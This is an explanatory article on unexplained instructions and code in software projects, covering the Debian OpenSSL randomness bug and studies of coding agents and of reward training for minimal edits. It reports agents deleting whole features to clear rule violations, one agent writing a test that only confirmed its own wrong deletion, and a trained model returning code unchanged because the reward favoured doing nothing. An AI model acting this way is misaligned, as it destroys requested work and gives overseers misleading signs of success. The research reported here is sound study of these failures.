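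Suppose the team adds five instructions with every commit. If nobody forgot why any instruction was added, deletions would eventually balance additions, and the file would settle at 5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 25 instructions. With forgetting, but the same project needs and team habits, the file keeps growing by about four instructions per commit and has roughly 408 after a hundred commits.

Chakrabarti fitted this model to the real histories and estimated that the chance of knowing the reason for an instruction halves every 3.1 commits, and that an instruction has about a 7% chance of being superfluous. On those figures, 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually.

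In the histories, older instructions are less likely to be deleted. Forgetting is an inference, since nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered. Another possible cause is that maintainers delete bad instructions early and keep the good ones. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fitted much worse. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is consistent with forgetting. But the model leaves out wholesale rewrites, which removed twice as many instructions as individual deletions did, so real files grow without limit only between rewrites.

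### Recording why an instruction is there

If lost reasons cause the growth, writing the reasons down should stop it, but only about 1% of the instructions contained a phrase that introduces a reason, such as "because" or "so that".

Chakrabarti tested the idea in an artificial setting built from IFEval, a benchmark of writing requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas. Each trial had two or three hidden requirements. In every round, one model (the executor) wrote a short text from a list of instructions. A second model (the maintainer) received only a vague complaint, such as "the response's word count is off", and could add or delete instructions. The maintainer had no memory of earlier rounds. In one arm, it could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted the instruction, the maintainer's guess about the hidden requirement, what would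 disprove that guess, and which guesses had already failed. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the executor could not.

Excess size compares the final list with the original instructions from which the benchmark derived the requirements:

excess size = (number of instructions / number in the original) − 1

| After 51 rounds | Average number of instructions | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
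|---|---|---|---|
| Without comments | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| With comments | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |
| Original instructions | 2.2 | 0% | 85.6% |

With comments, almost all of the excess disappeared and the texts got no worse. But neither arm came close to the original instructions, and an executor with no instructions already met 22% of the requirements. The maintainers with comments ended up with the right number of instructions, but often the wrong ones. Chakrabarti attributes both arms' shortfall to the vague feedback. The experiment shows that recorded reasons help a maintainer delete excess instructions, but gives no sign that they help it discover what people want.

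Small size is also an unreliable sign that the reasons helped. In a shorter experiment, maintainers who read comments from unrelated trials cut their lists just as much, but their texts met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. When the model wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the fixed fields, nearly all of the reduction in size disappeared. The benefit came from a record of specific failures and of guesses that had already turned out wrong.

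A much smaller test used real instruction files, which is closer to a team's situation. One model reconstructed the reasons for every instruction in 11 files from the projects' histories, and another pruned the files with or without those reasons. The second model deleted 17.1% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0% when it didn't. Agents working from the pruned files then followed 44.2% of the applicable instructions, compared with 37.6%. The test covered only one round of pruning, and the reconstructed reasons may be wrong, as may the motivations a model infers for old pull requests.

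The "Reason" line in the shop's rule about the orders module already covers most of this. When the finance team retires its scripts, a maintainer who reads that line will know they can remove the rule.

A rule can also become unnecessary without any such event, because a newer model no longer makes the mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures in copies of the repository, once with the fix that had followed and once without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure didn't occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent didn't update a count in the documentation, but an automatic check caught the error every time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that teams should retest their rules from time to time and remove the obsolete ones.

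A recorded failure makes such a retest possible because the team knows which task to repeat. But each condition had only three runs. If an agent still made a mistake in one run out of five, all three runs would be clean about half the time. That risk may be acceptable for a punctuation rule, but the team would need many more clean runs, or confirmation from the finance team, before deleting the rule about the orders module.

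## Deciding whether unexplained code may be removed

Maintainers who no longer know why an instruction is there tend to leave it in, which helps to explain why instruction files grow. Unexplained code poses the same problem, and a wrong deletion there can do more damage. Chesterton's principle tells an engineer to learn a thing's purpose before removing it, but not how to learn it or what to do when nobody knows. A coding agent could follow these steps:

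1. Find out who added the code, when, and in which function it sits.
2. Look for the issue, incident or review discussion that led to it.
3. Write down in one sentence what the code is probably for.
4. Test whether that purpose still holds.
5. Remove the code, keep it, or ask somebody who may know.

The sentence in step 3 makes a specific claim that a test or a colleague can show to be wrong. For the shop's unexplained refund check, it might read, "This stops the shop from sending the bank a refund of zero, which the bank rejects." The agent can then test this claim by sending a refund of zero to the bank's test system.

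### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a library that programs use for encryption, and Debian is a free operating system whose maintainers package such libraries and sometimes patch them. OpenSSL makes secret keys from random numbers, which it generates from a pool of unpredictable data. The function RAND_add mixes new data into the pool, and RAND_bytes draws random output from it.

On 19 April 2006, Richard Kettlewell filed the bug report *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) with Debian. Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program uses memory that nothing has filled yet, was producing a large number of warnings about OpenSSL. The warnings led to two lines in one file with the same instruction, MD_Update(&m,buf,j), which mixes the contents of a piece of memory into the random number generator's pool. The news site LWN explained two years later that line 247 was in the function RAND_add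 and line 467 was in RAND_bytes. Line 467 had the comment "purify complains", referring to another memory checker, and building OpenSSL with a flag called PURIFY left that line out.

The steps above would have separated the two lines.

| Step | Line 247 | Line 467 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and place | OpenSSL's developers, in the function that adds data to the pool | OpenSSL's developers, in the function that produces random output |
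| Linked discussion | Kettlewell's report did not concern this line | The comment and the flag show that developers had already dealt with such a warning |
| Likely purpose | To mix the caller's data into the pool | To mix in whatever the output memory already holds, in case it is unpredictable |
| Does the purpose still hold? | Yes, because nothing else in RAND_add puts that data into the pool | Barely, because OpenSSL already offered a version without the line |
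| Decision | Keep | Leave out by setting the flag |

Debian removed both lines. According to the blog Financial Cryptography (2008), Kettlewell had asked only about line 467, and the package's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, extended the fix to line 247. Russ Cox explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008) that other callers also triggered warnings at line 247, so the fault seemed to lie there.

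With line 247 gone, RAND_add no longer added anything to the pool. It still raised OpenSSL's estimate of how much unpredictable data the pool held, so the safeguard that should have reported an empty pool did not. The only remaining input that was even slightly unpredictable was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. Debian's key generator could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Debian closed the bug report as fixed on 14 May 2006, and Cox dates the faulty package to September. Debian published its security advisory, *DSA-1571-1* (2008), on 13 May 2008.

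Tests did not reveal the fault in all that time. Cox wrote that the broken generator would have passed any single-process randomness test he could imagine, because each stream of numbers still looked random. But two computers could easily produce the same stream. Repeated runs on one machine might not have shown this either, since operating systems usually assign process IDs in order and thousands of consecutive runs could all have produced different keys. Readers of Cox's post reported that Luciano Bello discovered the fault by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

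Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught the fault, but the purpose listed in the table suggests one. If line 247 makes the output depend on the caller's data, two processes with the same ID and different data should produce different output. Without the line, their output would have been the same. An engineer would be unlikely to think of that test before working out what the line was for.

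### Why asking did not help

Roeckx did ask OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. In his message of 1 May 2006, he admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", the random number generator. Someone with an OpenSSL address answered: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person reported building OpenSSL with the PURIFY flag and seeing no warnings. Using that flag would have been a safe solution, but the second person also supported removing the lines.

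Ben Laurie (2008), in *The perils of security tools*, blamed Debian's maintainers, who in his view "had not understood the bug before fixing it". But Roeckx had said himself that he didn't understand it, and he had consulted the people who should have. Cox thinks the developers probably answered without checking which lines Roeckx meant. Roeckx's message quoted both lines and their numbers but didn't name the functions. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, adds that the context is easy to miss in a diff because the same line of code appears in both places.

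One of Cox's readers also objected that help "with debugging" is different from permission to change the version that everybody uses. Cox had not read the exchange that way, but agreed that the reading was possible. If Roeckx had written "RAND_add will no longer add its input to the pool", somebody would probably have objected. An agent that asks before removing code should therefore name the function, state the purpose it has inferred, and say whether the change is temporary.

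### Recovering a reason from old discussions

OpenSSL's developers were still available to answer questions, but for older code an agent may have only what people wrote at the time. Sun and colleagues studied 63 commits and found 86 sentences explaining why somebody needed a change. Of these, 39 were in issue reports, 28 in pull requests and only 14 in commit messages. Just 3 of the 68 sets of inline comments in the changed code contained any rationale.

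Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool to collect these scattered reasons. It starts from a commit and follows references to issues, pull requests and reviews, then splits all the text into sentences. A language model labels each sentence as a goal, a need, an alternative that developers considered, or none of these. The model then writes a short summary from the labelled sentences.

The researchers tested Argus on 50 commits they had not used to develop it, and it found 93.2% of the sentences that belonged in one of the three categories. Its precision was 51.4%, so about half of its labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues chose to accept the low precision because a later step or a reader can discard an irrelevant sentence but can't recover a missing one.

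However, the summaries can contain wrong labels. In one test during development, the model labelled a complaint about error handling as an alternative solution, so the summary described an alternative that the developers had not recorded. An agent deciding whether to delete code should check each reason against the original sentence. Twelve Java programmers who tried the summaries found them useful for understanding changes, but the study didn't test whether the summaries improved decisions about removing code.

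### When the search finds nothing

A search for the reason behind a change often finds nothing, even when the change had a good reason. In the refund example, the check had a 40% chance of serving a purpose before anyone looked at its history. If useless checks never have a recorded reason, and useful ones lack one 46% of the time, as in the commits Sun and colleagues studied (29 of 63), then finding no reason lowers that chance to about 23%.

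Whether 23% is low enough depends on what each mistake would cost. With p as the chance that the code serves a purpose, removal makes sense if

p × cost of a wrong removal < (1 − p) × cost of keeping useless code

With a 23% chance that the check is needed, the team should remove it only if a wrong removal would do less than about 3.3 times as much harm as keeping a useless check. Keeping a useless check wastes a few seconds of each later reader's time. Sending the bank a request it can't handle may do much more harm, so the check should stay.

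Nobody knows these consequences exactly, but it helps to consider how soon anyone would notice a mistake and whether the team can get the same benefit without deleting anything. A wrong colour on a web page might draw a complaint within hours, while Debian's weak keys went unnoticed for well over a year. Debian could have got the same benefit by setting a flag. It also helps to run the program with and without the code on many inputs, as Goel and colleagues did with doubtful blocks. If the outputs differ, the agent has found out what the code does. If they don't, the code may still matter in a situation that nobody tried.

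An agent that searches for the reason behind a piece of code, finds none, and keeps the code should note this in a comment or in its final report. Otherwise the next agent has to repeat the search, and may assume the code was kept because somebody knew why it was there.

### Agents that delete the feature

An agent that skips these steps can remove code whose purpose is obvious. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, for example by letting a module that handles stored data import code from the web pages. Three Claude models, running in Claude Code, worked on every pull request five times. They had to compare each pull request with the project's conventions, fix any problems, and keep the change minimal.

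Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, removed the feature in 44 of its 125 runs. In these runs it eliminated the defect but also deleted a file that the pull request had added, or all the code in that file. For two pull requests that renamed something, undoing the rename also counted as removing the feature. If a new file breaks a rule, deleting the file is the quickest way to eliminate the violation.

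In other runs, the agents received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had each project's rules. Each finding located a violation and described what a repair should achieve. CodeAssure could also report that a file from the pull request had disappeared, and Wynter ran the experiment with and without this check. If CodeAssure still had findings after the agent's first attempt, the agent could make one more. In the table, a repair counts only if the code compiles and the feature is still there.

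| Model | No findings | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 removed, 32 repaired | 19 removed, 67 repaired | 7 removed, 86 repaired |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 removed, 57 repaired | 29 removed, 87 repaired | 2 removed, 113 repaired |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 removed, 56 repaired | 17 removed, 106 repaired | 0 removed, 116 repaired |

Telling the agents exactly what was wrong helped them repair more. Without the deletion check, though, Sonnet removed features almost as often as before, and Haiku did so slightly more often. The check nearly eliminated removals by Sonnet and Fable. Fable's extra repairs could be due to chance, partly because nine of its rewrites didn't compile. The agents had no compiler to test their rewrites.

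The check also misses code deleted from within a file, because it detects only files that are missing or empty. In 21 runs across the whole study, an agent repaired a Python pull request by deleting a validation step, which removed both the import that broke the rule and the behaviour that the pull request had added.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, and the planted defects broke the kinds of rules the checker tests for, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. The removals by agents working alone don't depend on the checker, though the same team wrote the scorer that counted them. Searching the project's history would not have prevented these removals, because each pull request was meant to add the code that the agent deleted. The agents needed to preserve the feature, and the deletion check made that requirement explicit.

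The agents also changed pull requests that had nothing wrong with them. On five correct pull requests, Fable edited the code in 20 of 25 runs and removed the feature in the other 5 runs. Wynter suggests that agents take a request to fix problems as a sign that problems exist.

### Clearing out code that really is obsolete

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which old code should be removed. They took the current versions of 34 popular Python projects and put back code that the developers had deleted in the past. In each of the 200 tasks, an agent had to find and remove the old code without damaging the current version. They kept a task only if the old code made at least one previously passing test file fail. The correct solution deletes an average of 257 lines from about 16 files.

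A task counts as resolved if all of the hidden test files pass at the end. Recovery is the share of failing test files that the agent fixed, or zero if it broke one that had worked. The third measure is

deletion coverage = obsolete lines that the agent deleted / all obsolete lines

| Model | Resolved | Recovery | Deletion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
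| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |

The numbers in the first column are low partly because a single failing test file leaves a task unresolved. Some models also ran out of time. DeepSeek reached the one-hour limit in 62% of its unresolved runs, while GPT-6 Astra never reached it.

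Agents also deleted code that the current version needed. On the 113 tasks where some test files passed at the start, the seven models caused at least one of those files to fail in 115 of 791 runs, or about 15%. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also fixed a failing test file, so fixing one part of the program did not ensure that the rest still worked.

In one task, Kimi K3 deleted an interface that the current program still used. It then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone. The test passed, but it only confirmed that the agent had done what it intended. A hidden test that called the interface failed.

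Yuan and colleagues removed each project's version history so that agents couldn't look up which code the developers had deleted. This was necessary for a fair test, but it also prevented the agents from finding out who had added a line and why. RepoClean therefore measures how well agents judge a line's purpose from the surrounding code. Whether they would do better with the history is unknown.

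### Agents that keep too much

On a subset of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to get the repository working again. Deletion coverage fell by 33 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 70% to 37%, and by 37 and 28 points for the other two models. Recovery changed much less, so the agents could repair much of the behaviour while leaving most of the obsolete code in place.

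*Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, says that agents seem to assume all existing code is there for a reason. They may add a fallback to protect a feature that somebody wrote yesterday and now wants to replace. Because agents don't remember why anything is there, each one preserves the constraints that earlier agents added. The post calls the result "a sort of thicket of Chesterton's Fences". It describes one person's experience and gives no figures.

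*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, the models left in place, on average, between 28% and 35% of the code that the developers had removed, depending on the model. In 29% of all patches that passed the tests, the model kept most of the old logic and added a condition that routed the program around it. Most often, the new condition handled the reported case and the old code still handled everything else.

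A patch that keeps code the developers deleted may still be a valid repair, since developers can delete code just to tidy up. To measure how often patches pass the tests without removing the old code, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose 34 tasks where deletion was a large part of the developers' patch and added a check that the old code was gone. Four newer models passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, and passed both the tests and the new check in 41.9%.

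Why agents keep the code is less clear. The blogger says they assume it has a purpose. But Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran 200 tasks that only asked for certain code to be deleted from one file, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed 21% of them. An explicit instruction against workarounds changed the tested models' success rates by at most 2.5 points. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to delete nearly stopped it from leaving code behind, but it still failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added new code. These failures look more like trouble deciding where a deletion should end than reluctance to remove old code.

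A general instruction to delete more code, or to delete less, would therefore probably trade one error for the other. For each change, a team can instead list the code that must be removed and the behaviour that must be preserved, then check both after the agent finishes.

### Code that may never have had a reason

Chesterton assumed that somebody built the fence for a reason. The blog post *Chesterton's Fence is no more* argues that programmers can no longer assume this. Its author found a function that fetched a value from Redis, a data store, and tried up to five times if the connection failed, waiting longer after each attempt. In the past, the author might have guessed that a colleague had added the retries after an outage. But a language model had written this code and, in the author's view, over-engineered a simple call.

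The author proposes treating any behaviour without a test as unnecessary and safe to remove. This gives a team a clear rule and a good reason to write tests. But the rule only works if the team has tested everything that matters, and it would have allowed the removal of line 247.

The procedure also works for code like the retry function. Suppose the version history shows that an agent added it when asked to read one value, with no linked incident. The starting estimate of the chance that it has a hidden reason should then be lower than for an engineer's code. The team can still identify its probable purpose, which is to survive a brief loss of connection. Its delays total 0.75 seconds, so the team can restart Redis in a test system, with and without the retries, and see whether users get errors.

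The retries may be useful even though nobody asked for them. Another program may also now rely on code that began as an accident. A team that knows an agent wrote the code has less reason to search for an old incident behind it, but still has to check what the code does now.

Whether to keep an unexplained line also depends on how many others there are. One needless check does little harm, but *Chesterton's Thicket* complains that a hundred can restrict every later change. A team with that problem may do better to set aside time to remove such code in separate small changes than to let an agent remove it while fixing something else.

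### Recording the reason with the change

Most of this detective work would be unnecessary if the person or agent who added the code had left a reason. *Lore* proposes a format for doing this in commit messages, using trailers, which are labelled lines at the end that Git can already search. They can record constraints on the solution, rejected alternatives, the author's confidence, warnings to later developers, and what the author did or didn't test. All of them are optional. A message for line 247 of OpenSSL might have looked like this:

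```
Let callers add unpredictable data to the random pool

Constraint: RAND_add uses its input nowhere else
Rejected: Rely on the process ID alone | too few possible values
Directive: Do not remove this line to silence a memory checker
Not-tested: Whether two machines can produce the same keys
```

Roeckx would have found the warning by looking up the commit that introduced the line. Anyone answering him could have found it too.

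A comment next to the line could have given the same warning, and people would have seen it without searching. *Lore* recommends commit messages instead because comments often become inaccurate as code changes, while a message stays attached to the change it describes. However, a constraint can lapse while the old message still states it. The proposal includes a command that lists possibly outdated constraints, but somebody would still have to check them.

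Agents could easily fill in these fields, but not always truthfully. An agent that added retries out of habit has no incident to cite and might invent one. *Lore* acknowledges that people may approve poor entries without reading them, and suggests automatic validation. Validation can find a missing field but can hardly tell whether a stated reason is true, so an honest "reason unknown" should be accepted.

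Nobody has yet reported a test of the format. *Lore* outlines a six-month test in which two teams would work on the same project, one with the trailers and one with ordinary messages, to compare how often their agents propose an approach that the team has already rejected. It would be useful to also ask both teams' agents to remove unexplained code, some of it needed and some not, and compare their mistakes.

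## Training the habit of small changes into a model

A team that relies on an instruction file, or on lessons from old commits kept beside the code, has to give them to the model again on every run. Training changes the model itself, so the habit of making small changes can persist without a reminder. Prompting was also only partly effective in tests by Zhu, Lim and Kan, where asking models to preserve the original code removed about a third of the excess editing.

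### Examples, preferred pairs and rewards

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to write each possible next token. Training adjusts these weights, and the common methods differ in the objective they use.

Developers could use the shop's basket function, which subtracts each price instead of adding it, in three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model the broken function with the correct repair, which replaces "-=" with "+=", and train the model to imitate that answer by making it more likely. With preferred pairs, they show the model two answers to the same task, perhaps the one-token repair and a version that replaces everything with "return sum(prices)", and make the first more likely relative to the second. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several repairs of its own, and a program gives each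 a score, called the reward. Training then makes the repairs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Zhu, Lim and Kan compared these methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They took 4,141 programming problems with correct solutions and added one to ten small faults to each solution. For fine-tuning, the model learned from repairs that exactly reversed the faults. In a second version, it wrote eight repairs per problem and learned from the three smallest that worked. For preference training, they paired its smallest working repair with its largest. For reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 repairs per problem.

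### When a correct repair scores below a failed one

The reward depends on the excess edit distance, which measures how much more a repair changes than the known fix does:

reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

For the three basket repairs from the earlier section on measurement, this gives:

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known fix | 0 | 0.100 |
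| Known fix and added check | 0.323 | −0.223 |
| return sum(prices) | 0.846 | −0.746 |
| Any repair that fails the tests | not used | −0.200 |

A working repair scores below a failed one once its excess passes 0.3. In this example, returning the broken function unchanged would score higher than either of the bulky repairs, although the shop would much rather have a bulky repair than a basket function that still subtracts. The penalty also depends on the length of the function. In a function of 100 tokens, the same added check would produce an excess of only 0.065 and a reward of 0.035.

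Such a harsh penalty did no visible damage in this experiment, probably because every problem had a small correct repair. In a separate comparison, rewarding only small edits worked almost as well as the full reward. Zhu, Lim and Kan attribute this largely to how they built the problems, in which a correct solution was one with minimal edits. When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, its excess was 0.189, nearly four times as high as with the full reward.

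### Results on unseen kinds of bug

The researchers tested the trained models on the kinds of fault used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as "min" in place of "max". They also measured general programming skill with LiveCodeBench, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Familiar bugs repaired | Unseen bugs repaired | Excess on unseen bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
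| Imitating the known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preferred pairs | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated the known fixes had mostly learned to reverse particular faults. Its tiny excess on unseen bugs was measured only on the repairs that worked, which were a minority. The model that learned from its own repairs handled unseen bugs as well as the remaining methods did, so imitation doesn't always fail this way, but it made larger edits and lost some general skill. Reinforcement learning gave the smallest edits of the three methods that coped with unseen bugs, and it was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. It kept its advantage when the model wrote eight repairs per problem instead of 16.

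In a rerun with exactly one fault per program, reinforcement learning raised the model's repair rate only slightly, from 74.5% to 75.3%, but cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024. Zhu, Lim and Kan conclude that minimal editing is a stylistic preference, and they could teach most of it by training a small set of additional weights.

The models, trained only on Python, were then tested on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. After training, the average number of edited tokens fell from 52 to 35 for the 4B model and from 40 to 35 for a 14B model. But the smaller model repaired only 7.4% of the bugs before training and 7.0% after, and the larger one 14.9% and 14.5%. The edit sizes therefore come from a small number of easy bugs, which may not be the same ones before and after training. The preference for small edits seems to carry over to Java, but whether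 it would hold for harder bugs is unknown.

### A gentler penalty

Training on tests alone may be one cause of over-editing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They counted how many repairs worked and how many of those changed no more lines than the known fix.

| Training | Python: works | Python: works and is minimal | Verilog: works | Verilog: works and is minimal |
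|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for passing tests | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for tests and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

When rewarded only for passing tests, the model repaired more programs but nearly stopped making minimal repairs in Verilog. In one example, a Python function was supposed to round halves away from zero, but its author had swapped the calls for rounding up and down. The model rewarded only for passing tests rewrote the whole function and got negative halves wrong, while the model also rewarded for small edits changed two lines.

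Ke and colleagues avoid the problem of a correct repair scoring below a failed one. A failed repair earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 − 0.05 × size penalty

The size penalty lies between 0 and 1 and compares each correct repair with the model's other correct repairs of the same bug. If the three basket repairs formed one group, their rewards would be about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. Even these small differences matter because reinforcement learning compares repairs within the group, and when all of them pass, their rewards differ only because of size. The method also doesn't need a known fix, which real bugs don't come with. However, it compares the model's repairs only with each other, so if every attempt is bulky, the least bulky one still earns a good score.

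In the full method, the penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts at a bug succeed, so that the model learns to repair bugs before it learns to keep its changes small. This safeguard made little difference in the Python tests. Without it, the model repaired 90.7% of the programs, and 81.7% with minimal changes. Making the penalty five times as heavy did more harm, lowering the two figures to 88.8% and 77.9%.

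Other reward designs limit the penalty or apply it only to certain changes. *BoostAPR* (2026) caps it, so once a change reaches a certain size, making it larger doesn't lower the reward further. *AiXapply* (2026) describes models that merge a given edit into a file, with a reward that is reduced for any change outside the intended region. A strict penalty makes sense for this task because the correct result is known exactly.

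### A reward that sometimes favours doing nothing

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used changes from real pull requests to Rust projects, with a focus on teams that use several models. Four open models tended to change more when editing another model's code than when editing their own. This held in 14 of 16 pairings, although only seven of the differences were statistically clear.

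They trained Olmo3 7B, the heaviest editor, on 355 tasks. In each one, it had to apply a developer's change to a function that another model had written. The reward multiplies a score for working code by a score for restraint:

reward = execution score × 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size / developer's edit size)

The execution score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that the function already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. Edit size is the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one. A large edit is penalised little if the developer's edit was also large. Neither of the other two teams' training problems required large edits.

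The training roughly halved the size of the model's edits. On functions written by Qwen3.5, for example, the average fell from 0.54 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the smallest edit by any of the tested models and 1 is the largest. A strict prompt that listed what to leave alone barely helped, with an average of 0.53. The share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.22, so failed attempts don't fully explain the smaller edits.

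In 19.9% of cases, the trained model returned the function unchanged. The reward formula may explain why. An unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests has an execution score of 0.6 and almost no size penalty, so it earns about 0.6. A perfect edit as large as the developer's earns 0.75, but a perfect edit with one and a half times as many changed characters and lines earns about 0.57, which is less than the model gets for changing nothing.

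The trained model also missed small changes that were necessary. One task was to replace the error type LexError with Reject, and a function had to return the new type. The untrained model made the change, but the trained model left the old type. Zhong and colleagues found that this kind of failure was especially common when a new name had to be used throughout the code.

### Rewarding similarity to developers' patches

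All of these rewards penalise size directly. A model could instead learn restraint by being rewarded for matching the patches that developers wrote. At Meta, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWE-RL*, using merged pull requests. They collected data from 4.6 million repositories, removed pull requests by bots, and selected bug fixes linked to an issue. The model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, received the issue and the full text of the relevant files. A patch in the wrong format earned −1. Any other patch earned between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text resembled the developers' patch. The reward didn't involve running tests.

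Suppose the accepted patch for the basket changes "-=" to "+=". If only the changed lines count, a model that writes "*=", which multiplies the prices, would get a reward of about 0.97. A model that writes the correct "return sum(prices)" would get about 0.44. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring equally good solutions that look different.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a record for its size in February 2025. That score is now well below those of the models that Goel and colleagues tested, which solved between 64% and 89%, but the reward is still interesting as a way to teach norms.

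Rewarding a model for matching the developers' own patch can teach it the norms that show in the text of a patch. Adding sixty unrequested lines to a one-line fix makes the patch much less similar to the developers' version and so lowers the reward. The reward also favours putting the fix where the developers put it and calling the same helper functions. The choice of input files also affects what the model learns. In early trials, Wei and colleagues showed the model only the files that developers had changed, and it learned to edit every file it saw. They then added related files that the developers had left alone.

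A finished patch, like the commit history, doesn't show what reviewers rejected. It also doesn't show approvals, freezes or staged releases. A model that leaves the shop's refund check alone because the developers did earns the same reward whether or not it can explain what the check is for. A convention used only in one small project probably has little influence on a model trained on millions of repositories, unless the surrounding code shows the convention. The model also learns the developers' excesses along with their restraint, including code that no test needs.

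Rewarding a model when its pull requests are accepted would bring in reviewers' judgement, but acceptance is a poor signal. Peralta and colleagues found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected because of constraints in the project's workflow, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. A model trained on these outcomes would often be penalised for something other than its patch.

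### Back to tests

Meta's later work moved away from imitating developers. In *CWM* (2025), a patch that passes all the hidden tests scores 1. Similarity to the developers' patch matters only when a patch fails, and then a close match scores 0 and a weaker one −1. Scoring failed patches this way helps the model find the right place in the code and learn from issues it can't yet solve. The new reward corrects the ranking of the basket repairs, since "return sum(prices)" now scores higher than "*=". But a working patch with sixty needless lines scores the same as the one-line fix, so the reward no longer favours smaller changes among working patches.

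Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, dropped the developers' patches and issue descriptions. A single model first breaks a working project by removing code or undoing old changes, and weakens the tests to hide the damage. It then repairs the project and is rewarded for passing the original tests. This training raised the model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by 10.4 and 7.8 points. Throughout training, it did better than the same model trained on human-written tasks.

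As training in cautious change, this method has two weaknesses that those scores don't measure. The researchers delete the project's version history before each repair so that the model can't look up the answer. This keeps the exercise fair, but the repairing model gets no practice in finding out why a line exists. It also has no incentive to keep its repair small. Given what Ke and colleagues found when they rewarded models only for passing tests, such training could make over-editing worse, though they worked with much smaller models and single functions.

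### When a large change is right

The experiments that taught small edits all used single functions. An agent in a real repository also has to decide which files to touch, whether to add tests, and whether the request calls for a wider change. The formula used by Zhu, Lim and Kan penalises only changes in excess of the known fix. It would therefore allow the rounding code in the earlier example, which the checkout and the refund page both need, to be moved into a shared function if the known fix did the same. But none of their problems needed such a change, so the model had no chance to learn when one is right.

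For work on whole repositories, a size penalty would also have to exclude tests. Otherwise agents would learn to stop writing them, since tests made up most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified. Goel and colleagues suggest removing code that the tests don't need from the fine-tuning examples. This targets the right stage, since agents write most of the unneeded code while constructing the fix. But it would also remove safeguards that no test covers, like the refund check, and a model trained on the result might learn to leave such safeguards out.

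A reward based on judgement can, in principle, accept a large edit that is necessary. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a production model that suggests edits as a developer types. A language model grades each suggestion on 14 criteria, including correctness and necessity, and can also reward making no suggestion. The editing model had a habit of inserting the right code a line or more from where it belonged. Adding corrected examples to the fine-tuning made no noticeable difference, so the developers turned to reinforcement learning. The main grader was unreliable at spotting the same mistake, and they had to build a second grader for it. A team that wants to reward good judgement about the scope of an edit would likewise first need a grader that can judge scope reliably.

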